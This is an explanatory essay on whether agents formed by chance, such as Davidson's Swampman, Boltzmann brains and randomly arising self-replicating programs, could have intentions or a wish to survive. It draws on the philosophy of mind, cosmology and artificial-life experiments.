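# Could an agent that arose by chance have real intentions and want to go on existing?

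## What is an agent that arises by chance, and what is in doubt about it?

An agent, in the ordinary sense, is something that has beliefs and aims and acts on them. Natural selection, learning or engineering helps to explain how every known agent came to be one. An agent formed by chance would be organised in the same way but have no such history. Philosophers use imaginary creatures like this to work out how much a mind depends on its history. Cosmologists have to consider them too, because some theories of the universe predict them.

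The best-known example is Swampman, whom the American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, his 1987 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning hits a dead tree. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements, and by coincidence the matter of the tree forms an exact physical replica of him. Nobody notices a difference when the replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to go on writing philosophy.

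Davidson still thought there was a difference. The replica does not recognise Davidson's friends: "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". It does not remember the house, and it means nothing by the sound "house" because it never learned the word among houses. Davidson even denied that the replica has any thoughts. In a footnote, he softened this considerably. He held that an object created by accident could think, and that the replica, Swampman, only needs time to interact with the world before his words and thoughts can be about things in it. In the same footnote, Davidson credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with a very similar example.

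The verdict rests on externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Hilary Putnam had argued for it by imagining two physically identical people, one of whom learned the word "water" around water and the other around a liquid that looks like it. He concluded that they mean different things by the word, although nothing inside them differs. In Davidson's story, Swampman has never learned any words at all. Davidson also argued from an ordinary case: if seeing the moon, and only that, prompts a person to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. He held that all thought and language ultimately depend on encounters like that, and Swampman has had none.

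Davidson compared thoughts with sunburn. Two patches of skin could match in every detail, but only the one burned by the sun would be sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and Davidson held that a thought is likewise still a state of the body. Much of the later dispute is about whether this comparison is a good one. The word "sunburn" describes a state and its cause, whereas a blister is called a "blister" however it came about. If "belief" works like "blister", Swampman has beliefs from the first second.

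Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier, in 1984, for a different reason. She imagined molecules in random motion happening to form your exact physical double, and held that the double would have no ideas, beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes. In *On Swampkinds*, she later explained that Davidson's worry was about the missing personal past, while hers was mainly about the missing evolutionary past, because she held that what a thought is about depends on what brains were selected to do. The difference matters because Swampman can acquire a personal past in a few months but can never acquire an evolutionary one.

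Many people find both verdicts unbelievable. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who holds that Swampman plainly thinks that it is Wednesday and that water is wet, because what matters is what would cause his thoughts, not what did. The paper also points out that it would be odd to excuse Swampman from responsibility for his actions on the grounds that he is not yet a thinking creature.

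Millikan argued that the dispute over Swampman is about more than words, because the sciences of the human mind generalise over a lineage to which he does not belong. She still took seriously the suspicion that it is only verbal, and borrowed an example from William James to state it. If a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him, has he gone around the squirrel? He has in one sense but not in another, and the two senses almost always apply together. Likewise, a man's thoughts about his wife normally come with an evolutionary past, a personal past that includes her, a certain wiring in the head and a disposition to respond to her in particular. Swampman has the wiring and seems to have the disposition, but he lacks both pasts. A plainer reason to doubt that the dispute is only verbal is that if the creature wants to live, that is presumably a reason not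 to kill it, whatever we call the want.

A more radical objection is that the story makes no sense. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* contends that a being that came into existence at an instant, in a different spot from Davidson, would have no motion at that instant. The paper also argues that it would not live in the present as people do, because the present that people experience has some duration. Such a being might start life insane, according to the paper, and everyone would see it. The point about motion looks weak, because a physical description of a body at an instant includes the velocities of its parts. An exact replica would therefore have its blood already flowing and its nerve cells in mid-discharge. The paper anticipates this reply and falls back on a metaphorical sense of "motion". The change of place is real but small, and a man who suddenly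 found himself a few metres to the left would merely be startled. If the replica does not experience a present in its first instant, it presumably would after a second or two.

### Four kinds of accident

Swampman is only one example of something like an agent arising by chance, and conclusions about him do not automatically apply to the others. The cases differ in what is accidental and in how long the result lasts.

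A small wheeled box that turns left or right according to the toss of a coin could happen to steer around every chair in a room and stop at its charging socket. An onlooker would think it was looking for the socket. But the accident lies only in the box's behaviour. The box has no organisation that ties its turns to the position of the socket, so it would have made the same turns if someone had moved the socket halfway through. The appearance of purpose is unlikely to last, because the chance of ten correct tosses in a row is 1 in 1,024 and halves with every further toss. Whatever one thinks of Swampman, this box is not trying to do anything. People who say that a chance-formed agent only *looks* purposeful often wrongly have a case like this in mind.

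With a complete organism such as Swampman, chance produces the structure, and only once. After that, his behaviour is no luckier than anyone else's. He crosses the street if a friend is on the other side and pushes harder if a door sticks, because his brain and muscles work as Davidson's did. He could last for a normal human lifetime, which is why Davidson could say that he needs only time.

The term "Boltzmann brain" goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in 1896 that the visible world might be a rare fluctuation in a universe that is otherwise in thermal equilibrium, the evenly mixed state in which nothing happens on the large scale. Arthur Eddington pointed out a problem with this idea in 1931. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so if the world were a fluctuation, observers should expect to find no more order around them than their own existence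 requires. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to a lone brain surrounded by near-equilibrium. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) defines a Boltzmann brain as matter that, together with its surroundings, is as close to equilibrium as it can be while still counting as an intelligent observer.

Carroll explains that such a brain usually assembles gradually, in a reversal of the way it will decay. If it will end by freezing and slowly coming apart, it began as pieces that slowly came together and then warmed up. Millikan ended her paper with a joke about making a Swampman by reversing the motion of every particle in a decomposed body. She noticed that the Swampman would himself run backwards, with light streaming out of his eyes and memories of movements he was about to make. In Carroll's picture, the brain runs backwards while it is assembling. After the point of lowest entropy,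 or greatest order, it runs forwards for as long as it can in surroundings that give it neither warmth nor food, which is usually said to be a moment.

A Boltzmann brain's memories do not record anything that happened to it. A photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence of the party, because the party helped cause the photograph. But if the photograph fluctuated into existence, the party need not have happened, and the same is true of a childhood that a Boltzmann brain remembers. Carroll is interested in this as a problem for cosmology, because a physicist who accepted a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains would have to distrust the observations that led her to the theory. The case matters to the question of minds because a Boltzmann brain, like Swampman, has no past, but unlike him it cannot make up for this by learning, since it has no body, nothing nearby to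 learn about, and no future in which to learn.

These two cases can overlap. Carroll notes that whole people, solar systems and galaxies could also fluctuate into existence, though far more rarely. A person who appeared along with a habitable planet would be in Swampman's position.

A simple replicator is a different case, because only the first ancestor arises by chance. Suppose that a short string of chemical units or computer instructions comes together by luck and happens to cause copies of itself. The second copy exists because the first one made it, and if copying errors produce variants that copy better or worse, later generations have an evolutionary history like any bacterium's. The millionth descendant therefore did not arise by chance, even if it is identical to the ancestor unit for unit. Each copy may be short-lived while the line continues for as long as materials last. The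 ancestor may not be much of an agent, since it may do nothing that anyone would describe as acting.

### Aboutness, plans and staying in existence

Philosophers call what Swampman may or may not have "intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, gloss it as aboutness: a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term can be misread as meaning doing things on purpose, but it covers more than intentions. If a woman believes that it is raining and intends to take her umbrella, both states have intentionality, since the belief is about the rain and the intention is about the umbrella. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, says that intentions are examples of intentionality just as beliefs are, and are no more essential to it. However, an agent with no states that are about anything has no intentions either.

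A mental state can be about something that does not exist. Children believe in Santa Claus, and Dennett and Haugeland observe that one can want a two-ton diamond even though there has never been one. So a Boltzmann brain's memory of a birthday party might be about a party that never took place, and therefore be false, rather than being about nothing.

Intentionality can be original or derived. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine, built in the United States, that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. The state "means" that a quarter has arrived, so if a metal slug triggers it, the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa triggers the same state, that state now "means" that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The state's intentionality is derived because what it is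 about depends on the people who make and use the machine, and can change even when nothing inside the machine does. Original intentionality, in Speaks's definition, cannot be explained by pointing to something else that already has intentionality. Most philosophers who accept the distinction attribute original intentionality to minds.

If lightning assembled a vending machine in an empty desert, its inner state would be about nothing, because there would be no designer or owner to make it a quarter-detecting state. Swampman has no designer either, so his states cannot get their aboutness from someone else unless someone starts using him as an instrument. Otherwise, they are either about things in their own right or not about anything.

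Dennett and Haugeland call the intuitive contrast between minds and artefacts a "persuasive theme (it is not really an argument)". They think the most promising approach is to deny that even human thoughts have an original kind of aboutness. If they are right, Swampman's lack of it would not make him different from Davidson.

Persisting is different from wanting to persist, though people often confuse the two. A boulder may sit on a hillside for ten thousand years without wanting anything. A hiker who jumps out of its way when it rolls does want to go on existing, whether or not she survives. How long something lasts is therefore no evidence of whether it wants to last. A replicator whose copies fill a pond may have no more preference for existing than the boulder does, while a Boltzmann brain might badly want to live another minute even if it disappears before then.

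### Three doubts

About any chance-formed agent, then, one can ask three things:

1. Are its states about anything?
2. Does its behaviour aim at anything?
3. Could it prefer to go on existing?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the others. Suppose lightning makes a working thermostat with a heater attached. It holds the room at 20 degrees, and if someone opens a window, the heater runs longer. The thermostat is goal-directed in the modest sense that it reaches or holds an outcome by adjusting to circumstances, and we can accept this without accepting that it has thoughts about temperature. A Boltzmann brain may have thoughts without being goal-directed. If Fodor is right about what fixes content, it could think that it is Wednesday, but it has no limbs and so no behaviour to aim at anything.

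A single creature may be able to think about some things but not others. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* describes a second, imaginary Swampman who formed 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He could hardly be thinking of Memphis, since it is a particular city that he has never had contact with and never will. But he may be able to think about houses or toasters, since a toaster is defined by what it does and not by where it is.

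Whether Swampman wants to survive depends on whether his states are about anything, because preferring to go on existing, in the full sense, means having a state that is about one's own future. If none of his states is about anything, he has no such preference, even if he runs from a bear. But his states could be about things without his wanting to survive. If the man in the swamp had wanted to die, his replica would have the same brain and, on any theory that gives the replica wishes, would want to die too. Swampman seems attached to life only because the story makes him a duplicate of a man who was, and that man was the product of a very long line of ancestors who survived. A chance assembly that duplicated nobody could have any wishes or none, and the accident would not favour wishes that keep it alive.

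## What do random systems produce, and how soon?

How long an agent would take to form at random depends on how much order has to arise by chance. Physicists measure disorder as entropy, which Boltzmann defined as S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike on the large scale and k is a constant. Air spread evenly through a room has higher entropy than air bunched up in one corner, because far more arrangements of its molecules look evenly spread. A system in equilibrium keeps moving among its arrangements, and the probability of a fluctuation that lowers its entropy by ΔS is of order exp(−ΔS/k).

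Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, gives the example of a gas that happens to gather in the left half of its chamber. Each molecule has a one-in-two chance of being on the left, so the probability that N independent molecules are all there is 1 in 2ᴺ. The entropy formula gives the same answer, because halving the space for each molecule divides W by 2ᴺ and so lowers S by kN log 2. Ten molecules would all be on the left in one look out of 1,024. An ordinary volume of gas has about 10²⁴ molecules, and the probability is then a decimal point followed by some 3 × 10²³ zeros. (Norton gives about 24 zeros, which must be a slip.)

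### Brains and worlds

Carroll's estimate for a lone brain is set in the far future, when the universe may be almost empty, with a temperature equivalent to about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. The brain's mass would have to come from a thin gas of very low-energy particles, and each particle that leaves the gas lowers the entropy by about k. So ΔS/k is roughly the energy in the brain's mass divided by the energy of one particle. Carroll takes 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter, as the least a working brain could need, which makes ΔS/k about 10⁶⁶. A human brain weighs over a thousand times more, but replacing 10⁶⁶ with 10⁶⁹ would change none of his conclusions.

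With a probability like exp(−10⁶⁶), the expected number of Boltzmann brains depends almost entirely on whether the universe lasts more or less forever. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each the size of our observable universe. One ends at about the present age of ours, and the expected number of Boltzmann brains in it is effectively zero. The other lasts for exp(10¹²²) seconds and contains about exp(10¹²²) of them, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers on his most generous assumption.

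The same formula shows why a lone brain is far more likely to arise by chance than an orderly world. For a planet with the mass of the Earth, ΔS/k would be about 10⁹⁴. Lone brains would therefore outnumber such planets by a factor of about exp(10⁹⁴), because subtracting the brain's 10⁶⁶ from the exponent barely changes it. Adding a sun for the planet to orbit would make ΔS/k much larger still.

Carroll argues that, starting from equilibrium, chance is much more likely to produce a brain directly than to produce a biosphere in which one could evolve. Evolution is much more likely than a fluctuation to produce a brain only where a biosphere already exists, and ours is far from equilibrium because the early universe was.

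Boltzmann brains might not form even in an everlasting universe. Carroll, Boddy and Pollack have argued that an expanding universe may settle into a stationary quantum state in which nothing happens, so no brain would ever assemble. Carroll admits that this depends on a disputed view of what counts as something happening in quantum mechanics. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) still treats Boltzmann brains as an obvious obstacle to a simple kind of cyclic cosmology, because such a universe would spend nearly all its time near equilibrium.

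Norton also doubts the classical arguments. The theorem that a system eventually returns close to its starting point holds for a gas in a box, but it may fail if space is infinite. Another argument is that, because the laws of physics work equally well in reverse, equilibrium can turn into a brain if a brain can decay into equilibrium. Norton points out that this would only produce a brain growing younger. A further argument is needed to show that the process could stop there and reverse.

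### Are we Boltzmann brains?

Some physicists have taken this reasoning to show that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. The world around you has low entropy, so either it fluctuated into that state just now or it came from a past with even lower entropy. Such a past would be even more improbable than the present state, so they conclude that the world probably just fluctuated into existence as it is, which would make your memories false.

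Carroll answers that anyone who believed this would have to distrust the theory that led to it. He calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it could be true but nobody could be justified in believing it. No observation could count against it, because the record of the observation might be a fluctuation too. He therefore proposes giving such theories a probability of about zero before looking at any evidence. Norton makes the same objection, which he credits to the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, and suggests that it may be enough to answer the argument.

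Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, locate the mistake more exactly. Laws of physics relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, so a physicist needs records of earlier moments to infer them. Unless she trusts those records, she has no reason to believe the laws, and the argument cannot start. But if she does trust them, she also has good reason to believe in the past they describe, and she is not a Boltzmann brain. They compare the argument to judging a murder case on part of the evidence. A video puts Bob in the victim's house and his fingerprints are on the gun, so anyone who sees only this evidence will convict him, but a second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and firing it.

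Wolpert and Rovelli claim less in a later paper with Scharnhorst, *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (2025), which treats the entropy of the universe as a random process that looks the same forwards and backwards. We can work out its probable history only by fixing its value at some moment, and the laws of physics do not determine which moment to choose. If we fix only the present value, we get a fluctuation. If we fix only a very low value in the early universe, we get the history that most people believe in. Wolpert and colleagues do not choose between these. They say that the charge of circularity defeats one argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis but does not refute the hypothesis itself. That seems right, but a hypothesis with no good argument for it is in the same position as the idea that life is a dream.

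Norton has another objection, though he is unsure how much it proves. You remember the sun rising on each of the last 365 days. If your memories were accidental, they could show any of 2³⁶⁵ patterns of sunrise and no sunrise, and only one has the sun rising every day. Fluctuations should therefore produce mostly what he calls "batty brains", with chaotic memories and chaotic opinions about whether to trust them. This does not answer Carroll's version of the problem, which compares only observers with exactly our memories and data and so excludes batty brains. But it does imply that Swampman, with his coherent memories and sensible habits, would be a very rare exception among minds formed by chance. Most would presumably have wishes as jumbled as their memories.

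### Programs that run on one another

A brain would take too long to form by chance for anyone to observe it, but a computer can test billions of random programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with random programs, usually 131,072 of them, and let them run on one another. Each program was a string of 64 bytes. In their main language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Some move one of two pointers, called heads, a step left or right. Others add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop.

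A single interaction goes like this:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It starts at the first byte and works along the tape, carrying out the instructions it meets and passing over all other bytes.
3. Because the instructions and the data are on the same tape, an instruction can change any byte in either half, including instructions that have not run yet.
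4. The run stops when the program ends, when a loop marker has no partner, or after 8,192 steps.
5. The computer cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back in the soup.

The experimenters set no goal and did not score the programs. The soup stayed the same size, so a program could copy itself only by overwriting another program.

One of the replicators that appeared in this way has a loop containing the instructions `{.>`. The first moves the write head one place to the left, the second copies a byte from the read head to the write head, and the third moves the read head one place to the right. As the loop repeats, it writes the program backwards into its neighbour's half of the tape. Reversing most programs would ruin them, but this one reads the same in both directions, so the copy works.

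In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tested whether the replicators had been there from the start. Only 3 of 1,000 new soups had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of soups that were each given one hand-written replicator. Random mutation did not seem to be responsible either, since takeovers were at least as common without it. The team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

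However, they could detect replicators only after a takeover, because they looked for them by compressing the contents of the soup. Random bytes hardly compress at all, whereas thousands of copies of one program compress very well. A replicator that appeared and was soon overwritten would not show up in this measurement. This could easily happen, because in half of its interactions a lone replicator is in the second half of the tape, where the other program's code runs first and may destroy it.

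### How much luck a replicator needs

Two years later, some of the same researchers described a test for whether a single program copies itself (Knierim, Versari and colleagues 2026, *BFF*). They put the program in the first half of a tape, fill the second half with random bytes and run it. They then move whatever is in the second half to the first half of a new tape, fill the rest with fresh random bytes and run that. Only a program that copies itself will have left a working descendant after five runs. They repeat this in nine separate chains with different random bytes and count how many of the 64 positions still match the original, or each other, in at least three chains. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. It does not need a perfect score, because some of its bytes may do nothing.

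The test uses an odd number of runs because some replicators write their copies backwards. On the fifth run, the first half of the tape holds a fourth-generation copy, which is the right way round again. The test is still imperfect, because one kind of program, which shifts itself by two places whenever it copies itself, can score 56 even though its descendants will eventually destroy their own copying code.

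With this test, Knierim and colleagues compared the soup with random sampling. In the soup, the first replicator appeared after about 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs tested, since each interaction can change two programs. When they instead drew 64-byte strings uniformly at random, they had to test about 29 million, so interaction reduced the number of programs needed by a factor of only about six.

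These numbers are surprisingly small. A string of 64 bytes contains 512 bits, so the chance of drawing one particular string is 1 in 2⁵¹², or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴. If only one string could replicate, no computer would ever find it. But 29 million is a little less than 2²⁵, so roughly 2⁴⁸⁷ of the 2⁵¹² possible strings would pass the test, and drawing one of them is about as likely as getting three particular bytes exactly right. Written in the form of the physical formula, a chance of 1 in 29 million is about exp(−17), whereas the chance of Carroll's brain is exp(−10⁶⁶).

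Replicators need even less luck to appear if the bytes come from a better distribution. Knierim and colleagues chose an instruction half the time and a do-nothing byte the other half, which reduced the wait to about 450,000 programs. They then added the value 64 to the instruction group, because it helps a program to start with its two heads exactly one program-length apart. This reduced the wait to about 94,000 programs, or between 16 and 17 bits. The eight bits saved reflect what the experimenters knew about how replicators work. Knierim and colleagues compare this to a chemical soup that is already rich in the precursors of life.

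Drawing a whole new string each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also started with random programs and changed each byte with a small probability between tests. The table gives the average number of programs tested before a replicator appeared, which can be compared with the soup's 5 million.

| How new bytes are chosen | Whole string redrawn | 1 byte in 50 changed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
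|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 29 million | 200 million | 440 million | 950 million |
| As often as the soup writes them | 1.7 million | 10 million | 19 million | 35 million |
| Half instructions | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 4.1 million | 7.9 million |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 520,000 | 990,000 | 1.9 million |

Before a takeover, interactions in the soup change 1% to 2% of bytes. At those rates, uniform mutation is 40 to 90 times slower than the soup, and only mutation with the two hand-tuned distributions is faster than the soup. So the finding that chance does at least as well as interaction holds only when the random bytes are drawn from a well-chosen distribution.

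### Appearing and taking over

The 2026 results change how we should read the 2024 results. Chance alone can produce a first replicator, but replicators can become common only if programs interact. If every program mutates on its own and never runs on another, a replicator has nothing to copy itself into, and the next few mutations will probably break it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that interaction mattered so much because they were measuring takeovers by replicators, not the appearance of the first one.

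Another experiment by Knierim and colleagues supports this. They tested whether replicators were built up in stages, from pieces that had themselves been copied and joined earlier. They cancelled any interaction that would exceed a set depth of successive joins, which should have prevented replicators if they were built this way. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly at the strictest limits, but they no longer took over the soup.

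Random programs do not always give rise to replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. A replicator they put into the soup often took over quickly, but none appeared in billions of runs that started from random programs. None appeared in a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator, either. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is an important part of the explanation, though not all of it.

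Some systems can never produce replicators, however long they run, even though they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed one such system, a cellular automaton in which a row of cells all change according to one local rule. Moving "heads" do the computing, and they halt for good when they meet each other or enter a cell that another head has marked. The paper proves that no pattern in this system can replicate in a non-trivial sense, because no head can pass on what it has to another. Non-trivial replication requires the copies to be active patterns, since otherwise a drop of red dye spreading through water would count as a replicator.

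### Copying and solving problems

A BFF replicator does little except copy itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether replicators that began as random bytes could also come to do something else. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave those in each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n.

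Before a program can interact, the computer tests it on three numbers between 0 and 15. If all three answers are right, the program interacts with a probability close to 1, less a small penalty for every step it used. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. In the interaction, the computer joins the program to a partner and runs the result, much as in BFF. The partner is usually a neighbour, but in 5% of cases it can come from any niche. The computer never copies a program as a reward for solving the problem, so a program that gets the right answer but cannot copy itself will eventually be replaced by one that can.

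Over a million epochs, programs that could both copy themselves and solve their problem came to dominate many of the niches. The first replicators were long chains of paired instructions, with each pair copying two bytes into the partner program. These chains filled all 32 bytes, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. They were later replaced by replicators that used a single Z80 instruction, LDIR, which copies a whole block of memory. An LDIR replicator needs as few as four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic, and it is more likely to survive mutation. LDIR replicators also took over when the experimenters removed the problems, but more slowly. When the experimenters disabled LDIR and most of its related instructions, a longer copying loop took over instead, but without the problems its takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

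The penalty for extra steps had an unexpected effect in a minority of runs. During a test, the computer puts the input number in a part of the processor called register D, so register D is not zero in 15 cases out of 16. During an interaction, register D always starts at zero. In these runs, programs evolved that stop early if register D is not zero and otherwise carry on to the copying stage. They take fewer steps in most tests, where steps are penalized, and still replicate during interactions.

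Without exchange between niches, no niche got beyond first-degree polynomials. Cicala and colleagues also gave a single problem to the entire population, 32 times as many programs as a niche holds, and repeated this for each of the 32 problems. At most 15 were solved. A little exchange let programs that had evolved on an easier problem spread to a harder one and serve as a starting point there. Having to copy themselves still held the programs back, since the population solved more of the hard problems when the computer did the copying.

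Chance and interaction produced the first replicators in this study, but the experimenters shaped the problem-solving by choosing the polynomials and rewarding right answers with more interactions. The later programs are also products of selection, which many philosophers regard as a source of genuine function.

A replicator is not yet an agent with beliefs. The four-byte LDIR program copies itself over its partner whether the partner is random noise, a rival or an identical copy. Nothing in it registers which of these is there, so it has nothing to be wrong about. The programs that check register D come a little closer, because they behave differently in a test than in an interaction. They are about as sophisticated as a thermostat, and they evolved through many generations of selection.

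There is also no sign that a replicator prefers to go on existing, even if its copies fill the soup by overwriting other programs. The BFF replicator with the `{.>` loop has no instruction that protects it. If it lands in the second half of a tape and the other program starts overwriting it, it does nothing to stop this.

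## Must an intention have a history behind it?

The Z80 programs that check register D do so because earlier programs with that check copied themselves more successfully. People have hearts for a similar reason. Several philosophers think this kind of history also explains what it is to have a belief or an intention, so nothing can intend to fetch an umbrella unless it has the right sort of past.

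Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they all hold that the standards for counting a belief as true or false derive from the standards for counting an organ as working or failing. They therefore need an account of what organs are for.

### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but nobody thinks that hearts are for thumping. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the difference lies in why hearts are there. In his formula, which an older edition of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out, the function of X is Z if and only if:

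1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

The first condition makes malfunction hard to explain, since having a heart that cannot pump does not result in pumping. Under the second, some effects count as functions when they are not. Suppose a man grips a pole, his grip lets electricity run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is hardly what the grip is for. Wright later accepted this objection and required the effect to be beneficial.

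Millikan and Karen Neander avoided both problems by defining function in terms of natural selection. In Neander's 1991 version, a part's function, called its selected-effect function, is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes for it. Because the function depends on what earlier parts did, a part can have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer do so. Some philosophers add that only recent selection counts, since a penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flying.

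On this definition, Swampman's heart has no function. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as an exact double of himself forms. Both clutch their chests in pain. Lalor's heart is failing to perform its function, but by the definition the double's heart has no function to fail at. Many people would rather give up the definition than accept this. Christopher Boorse had already imagined a population of rabbits that formed by accident, and he thought we could still say what their parts were for.

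### How a state can be wrong

Functions matter to aboutness because a state that is about something can usually be mistaken. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. The fox caused her mental state, so on this theory the state represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The theory rules out every other error in the same way. But if the state has the function of occurring when there is a cat, it can fail to perform that function, as the pineal gland can fail to perform its own.

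The standard example is a frog, which will flick its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The object is usually a fly, but it could be a pellet that an experimenter has rolled past. Millikan works out what the frog's visual state represents by looking at the prey-catching system that uses it. That system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. So the state means that there is frog food there, and it is false when the object is a pellet. The food only had to be there often enough for the system to be worth having.

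Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the state. Selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On her theory, the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, so the frog is right about the pellet. A brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand would be wrong.

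Fodor took this sort of disagreement to show that selection cannot determine what a state is about. If all the small, dark, moving things around the pond were flies, snapping at small, dark, moving things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always went together, but only the pumping helped to keep hearts in existence. This does not settle the frog's case, though, because the frog got fed by catching small, dark things, so their being small and dark contributed along with their being nutritious. Millikan's and Neander's theories give definite answers only because each adds a rule about which part of the history counts.

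Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards mud that is free of oxygen, which they need to avoid. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske first concluded that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing have states with a definite content. He later dropped that condition, but learning remained important to his account of why creatures act.

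### What a desire is for

Most work in teleosemantics is about states that resemble beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. An intention also needs something that resembles a desire. The British philosopher David Papineau derives the content of beliefs from desires. In his theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. People want food, rather than merely being in a state that makes them chew, because earlier desires of that type got people fed. If the desire for food combines with a belief to send you to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire. Millikan's account of desire is roughly similar.

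New desires are a problem for Papineau. Someone could want to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured the desire. Other desires, such as for rain tomorrow or to be immortal, can do nothing to bring about what is desired. The obvious reply is that a desire gets its content from its concepts, as a sentence gets its meaning from its words, and that only the concepts need a history. But then Papineau has to explain why the desire for food does not work in the same way.

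The wish to stay alive is an easier case than the wish for immortality, because having it often keeps people alive. It could be a desire for survival in Papineau's sense. However, selection may have favoured narrower desires, such as the desire to get away from heights or snakes, in which case the general wish would have to be built from concepts.

We might also mistake a desire for something else for a desire to survive. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to see red things. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation solely because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents fewer snorf in that direction, and she accepts this result. But the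 kimu might not recognise a snorf if they saw one, and they would happily run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. It seems much more natural to say that they like red. Neander's theory gives that answer, because it ties what the state represents to what triggers it.

Dretske holds that the history that matters to action takes place within a single life. Suppose a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food when a light is on. Before the training, a state in its brain already indicated whether the light was on, but that state played no part in moving its paws. Training gives the state control of the pressing *because* it indicates whether the light is on. What the state indicates then helps explain what the rat does, and in this sense learning turns the state's content into a reason for acting.

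Suppose it rains on Swampman's first day and he picks up an umbrella. On Millikan's theory, the state that moves his arm is not a desire to keep dry, because it has no ancestors that selection favoured for keeping anyone dry. On Dretske's theory, a state in his head may indicate rain as reliably as it did in Davidson's head, but that is not why it moves his arm, because no learning gave it control of the arm. If he jumps back from an oncoming car, we can't say on either theory that he did it because he wanted to live.

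### The missing encounters

Davidson reached the same verdict without mentioning functions, because he based it on the lack of past contact with friends and houses, not on the lack of ancestry. An agent could meet one of these requirements without the other. Suppose lightning makes a newborn baby and a family brings it up. It would have all the encounters that Davidson asks for, and he could allow that it grows up to think about its parents and its toys, but it would never have the ancestry that Millikan asks for. A human brain that grew in a vat without contact with the world would have the ancestry but lack the encounters.

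One of the best arguments for something like Davidson's requirement comes from Millikan. Suppose Swampman's word "wife" is about Davidson's wife because she is the person he would respond to. We then have to say which encounters "would" covers. His actual responses are a poor guide, since he might mistake her sister for her in the garden and never find out. He may also have a word, such as "molybdenum", that he never gets to use. We therefore have to count encounters he could have had, and it is unclear which ones. If they include any arrangement of the people who exist, then whom he is thinking of could depend on whether she has a double in Australia who might have lived in Berkeley. We could count only encounters under normal conditions, but Davidson learned to recognise his wife under certain conditions, whereas Swampman has learned nothing that could make some conditions the normal ones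 for him.

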